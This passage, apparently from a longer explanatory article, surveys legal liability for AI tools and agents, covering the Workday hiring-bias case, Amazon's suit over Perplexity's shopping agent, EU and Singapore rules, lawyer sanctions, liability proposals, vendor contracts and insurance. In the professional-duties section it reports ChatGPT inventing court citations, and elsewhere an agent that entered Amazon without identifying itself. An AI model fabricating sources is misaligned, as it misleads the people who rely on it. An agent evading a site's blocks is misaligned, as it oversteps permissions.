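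Judge Rita Lin saw no reason to treat a vendor differently because it screens people with software instead of staff. If the law did, she reasoned, employers could hand decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal to outside software and leave applicants with little recourse. She asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers using the tool wouldn't know this, so they wouldn't have discriminated intentionally. Unless the vendor could be liable, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination.

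Under the order, the rule doesn't cover vendors that take no part in the decision. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't covered, and neither is an email provider that delivers the rejections. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant to discriminate. That left the claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever its purpose.

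The case has grown since then but has not reached a trial:

- In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective age claim. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, points out that the standard for this step is low and that a court looks more closely after the parties have exchanged evidence.
- On 22 June 2026, she allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under this law Workday answers directly for its own conduct, so its liability doesn't depend on first proving a customer liable.
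- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal part of the case early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
- On 10 November, Workday asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse a wider class action that could cover millions. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that a hearing on the wider class is due in March.

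No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. In 2024, Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. Workday denies them and says its tools make no hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*. Workday now argues that the plaintiffs haven't shown it decided anything for its customers, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. It also says each employer sets up the software differently and most never used one of the three disputed features.

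This factual dispute matters to anyone who sells agents, because the more an agent decides for itself, the harder it is for its vendor to compare it to a spreadsheet. But the 2024 ruling rests on the wording of discrimination law, so it doesn't make the vendor of an invoice agent liable for a wrong payment. It also doesn't release the employers that use Workday's tools from liability.

### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

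A user can also permit an agent to enter a website whose owner forbids the agent to enter. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an Assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The browser runs on the user's computer, but the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

Amazon told Perplexity to stay out and complained that the Assistant didn't identify itself, which made it harder to block. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a judge who had called the decision close ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant away from customers' accounts.

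The federal appeals court for the western states lifted that order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, concluded that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The hacking law applies to persons, and the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user enters Amazon's site with the tool's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but its servers never connect to Amazon's.

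Amazon relied on an earlier case in which the same court had held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith noted that the court had assumed access in that case without discussing it. He also gave weight to the rule that courts resolve ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, customers who asked it to shop for them might have committed a crime by helping.

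The ruling concerns only a temporary order, not the final outcome, and addresses only the meaning of "access" on these facts. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for the harm an agent causes, and whether a company with more control over its agent might count as entering a site. *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), from the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor, advises companies that run agents to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their users visit.

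Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the August ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed a revised complaint. A judge has since removed parts of it but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

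For people who send agents to websites, the most important part of the August opinion is a footnote confirming that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In September, Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, and told users that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). A user whose agent is not hacking may therefore still be breaking a contract, and could lose their account.

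### Duties set by statute

Those cases apply older law to new software. Some newer laws impose duties before any harm occurs.

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many used for recruitment, managing workers and assessing people's credit. An agent that ranks job applicants will usually fall into this group, while one that matches invoices to purchase orders usually won't. For high-risk systems, the Act divides responsibility for oversight:

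- Article 14 covers design. The provider must build the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it.
- Article 26 covers use. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must also tell affected workers before it starts using such a system.

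Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Naming a reviewer who has no time or power to intervene would not satisfy Article 26.

Under the original timetable, both articles were to apply to systems such as recruitment tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that start date to as late as 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. A firm should check the amended timetable for its type of system before relying on these dates.

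The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives injured people a right to compensation, which the AI Act itself does not. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by its later updates.

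The directive will help few businesses whose agents make mistakes. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as $60,000 spent on unwanted licences. A separate proposal on fault-based claims involving AI might have helped more people, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

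In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework specifically for AI agents. It advises organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly. It creates no new penalties, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do. A court might use such guidance as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

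Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took proper care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

### Professional duties

Members of some professions have personal duties that they can't pass to software. Lawyers are the clearest example, because courts can punish them directly. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using AI, but lawyers have to make sure their filings are accurate, and these two had stood by the false cases after others questioned them.

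Some judges have since decided that fines are too weak. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 case in Alabama, a judge publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the bar authorities. Only one had used ChatGPT, which invented the citations, but the other two had put their names to the filings without checking them.

Under the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance, how much a lawyer must check an AI tool's work depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers' existing duties to supervise junior colleagues and outside help also apply to using these tools. A lawyer who delegates a brief to an agent therefore can't defend an invented citation by showing that the agent is usually accurate. This standard is stricter than the test in Moffatt's case but easier to meet, since a lawyer can look up every citation before filing.

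### Proposals for allocating the loss

Most office work has no such rule, and legal scholars disagree about what should apply instead. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that many laws depend on intent, which AI lacks. They would therefore judge the people and companies that use AI by an objective standard, such as reasonable care. They also argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

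Anat Lior, in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, prefers strict liability, under which a firm pays for harm its agent causes even if the firm was careful. She compares this with an employer's automatic liability for its staff. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives and monitoring designed for people will work on systems that act so fast and at such scale. He wants agents to be visible to outsiders, and he wants clear liability rules, which would give developers duties of their own.

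The earlier example of the accounting firm whose agent overstated a client's bank balance shows where these proposals differ. Suppose that comparing the balance with the bank statement costs the firm $5 in staff time and always catches such an error, and that an error costs the client $40,000 on average. American courts sometimes treat a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents:

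- If one email in 2,000 contains such an error, the expected harm is $20 per email. Skipping the $5 check is careless, and the firm pays under either rule.
- If one email in 20,000 does, the expected harm is $2. Skipping the check is reasonable, so under an objective standard the client bears the loss. Under strict liability, the firm still pays.

As agents improve, more of their remaining errors will resemble the second case. An objective standard would then leave more losses with clients, who had no part in choosing the agent. Strict liability would make the firm count clients' losses when it decides how much to delegate, though it still would not make the firm carry out a $5 check that saves only $2.

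| Proposal | Who can prevent the harm | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Objective standard of care for the firm | The firm controls the instructions, files and checks, but has little reason to do more than the standard requires. | The firm or its insurer pays for carelessness. The client bears the other losses. |
| Strict liability for the firm | The firm has the same control and also a reason to delegate less where errors are costly. | A small firm may go bankrupt before the client receives full compensation. |
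| Duties on the developer | The developer can fix a faulty update for every customer at once, but can't see an outdated spreadsheet in one firm's folder. | A large developer can pay. A start-up or the maker of a free model may not be able to. |

In this example, the fairest arrangement is probably for the firm to compensate the client and then recover part of the money from the vendor if the update contributed to the error. The client would have to deal with only one company, and each company would have a reason to fix what it controls. But the firm would have to prove that the update contributed, which is hard without the vendor's records. Strict liability could also discourage firms from using agents that make fewer errors than the staff they replace, unless firms are equally liable for staff errors.

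### What vendor contracts and insurers exclude

The firm's contract with its vendor may block even that recovery. Standard contracts for business software usually disclaim any promise that the output is accurate and make the customer responsible for checking it. They often exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits, and limit the vendor's total liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, an accounting firm that pays $1,000 a month for its agent could recover at most $12,000 of a $40,000 loss.

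Many vendors promise to defend customers against claims that the output infringes someone's copyright, but that promise wouldn't cover an error such as a wrong bank balance. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher limit on the vendor's liability, or a promise to give notice of updates and hand over logs after an incident.

These limits apply only between the two companies. A rejected job applicant hasn't signed anything that caps what Workday might owe, and the accounting firm's client can claim the full $40,000 from the firm.

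Insurance may not cover the difference. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, defamation and similar claims arising from generative AI. These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which seldom cover a client's purely financial loss anyway. The accounting firm would need professional liability insurance for that, but some insurers have drafted AI exclusions for those policies too. W. R. Berkley has written one that excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI.

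If a policy doesn't mention AI, it may cover an agent's mistake as it would an employee's, but the insurer could argue that no person provided the professional service the policy describes. Specialist policies are also appearing. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Before allowing an agent to send emails without human approval, a firm should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers them.
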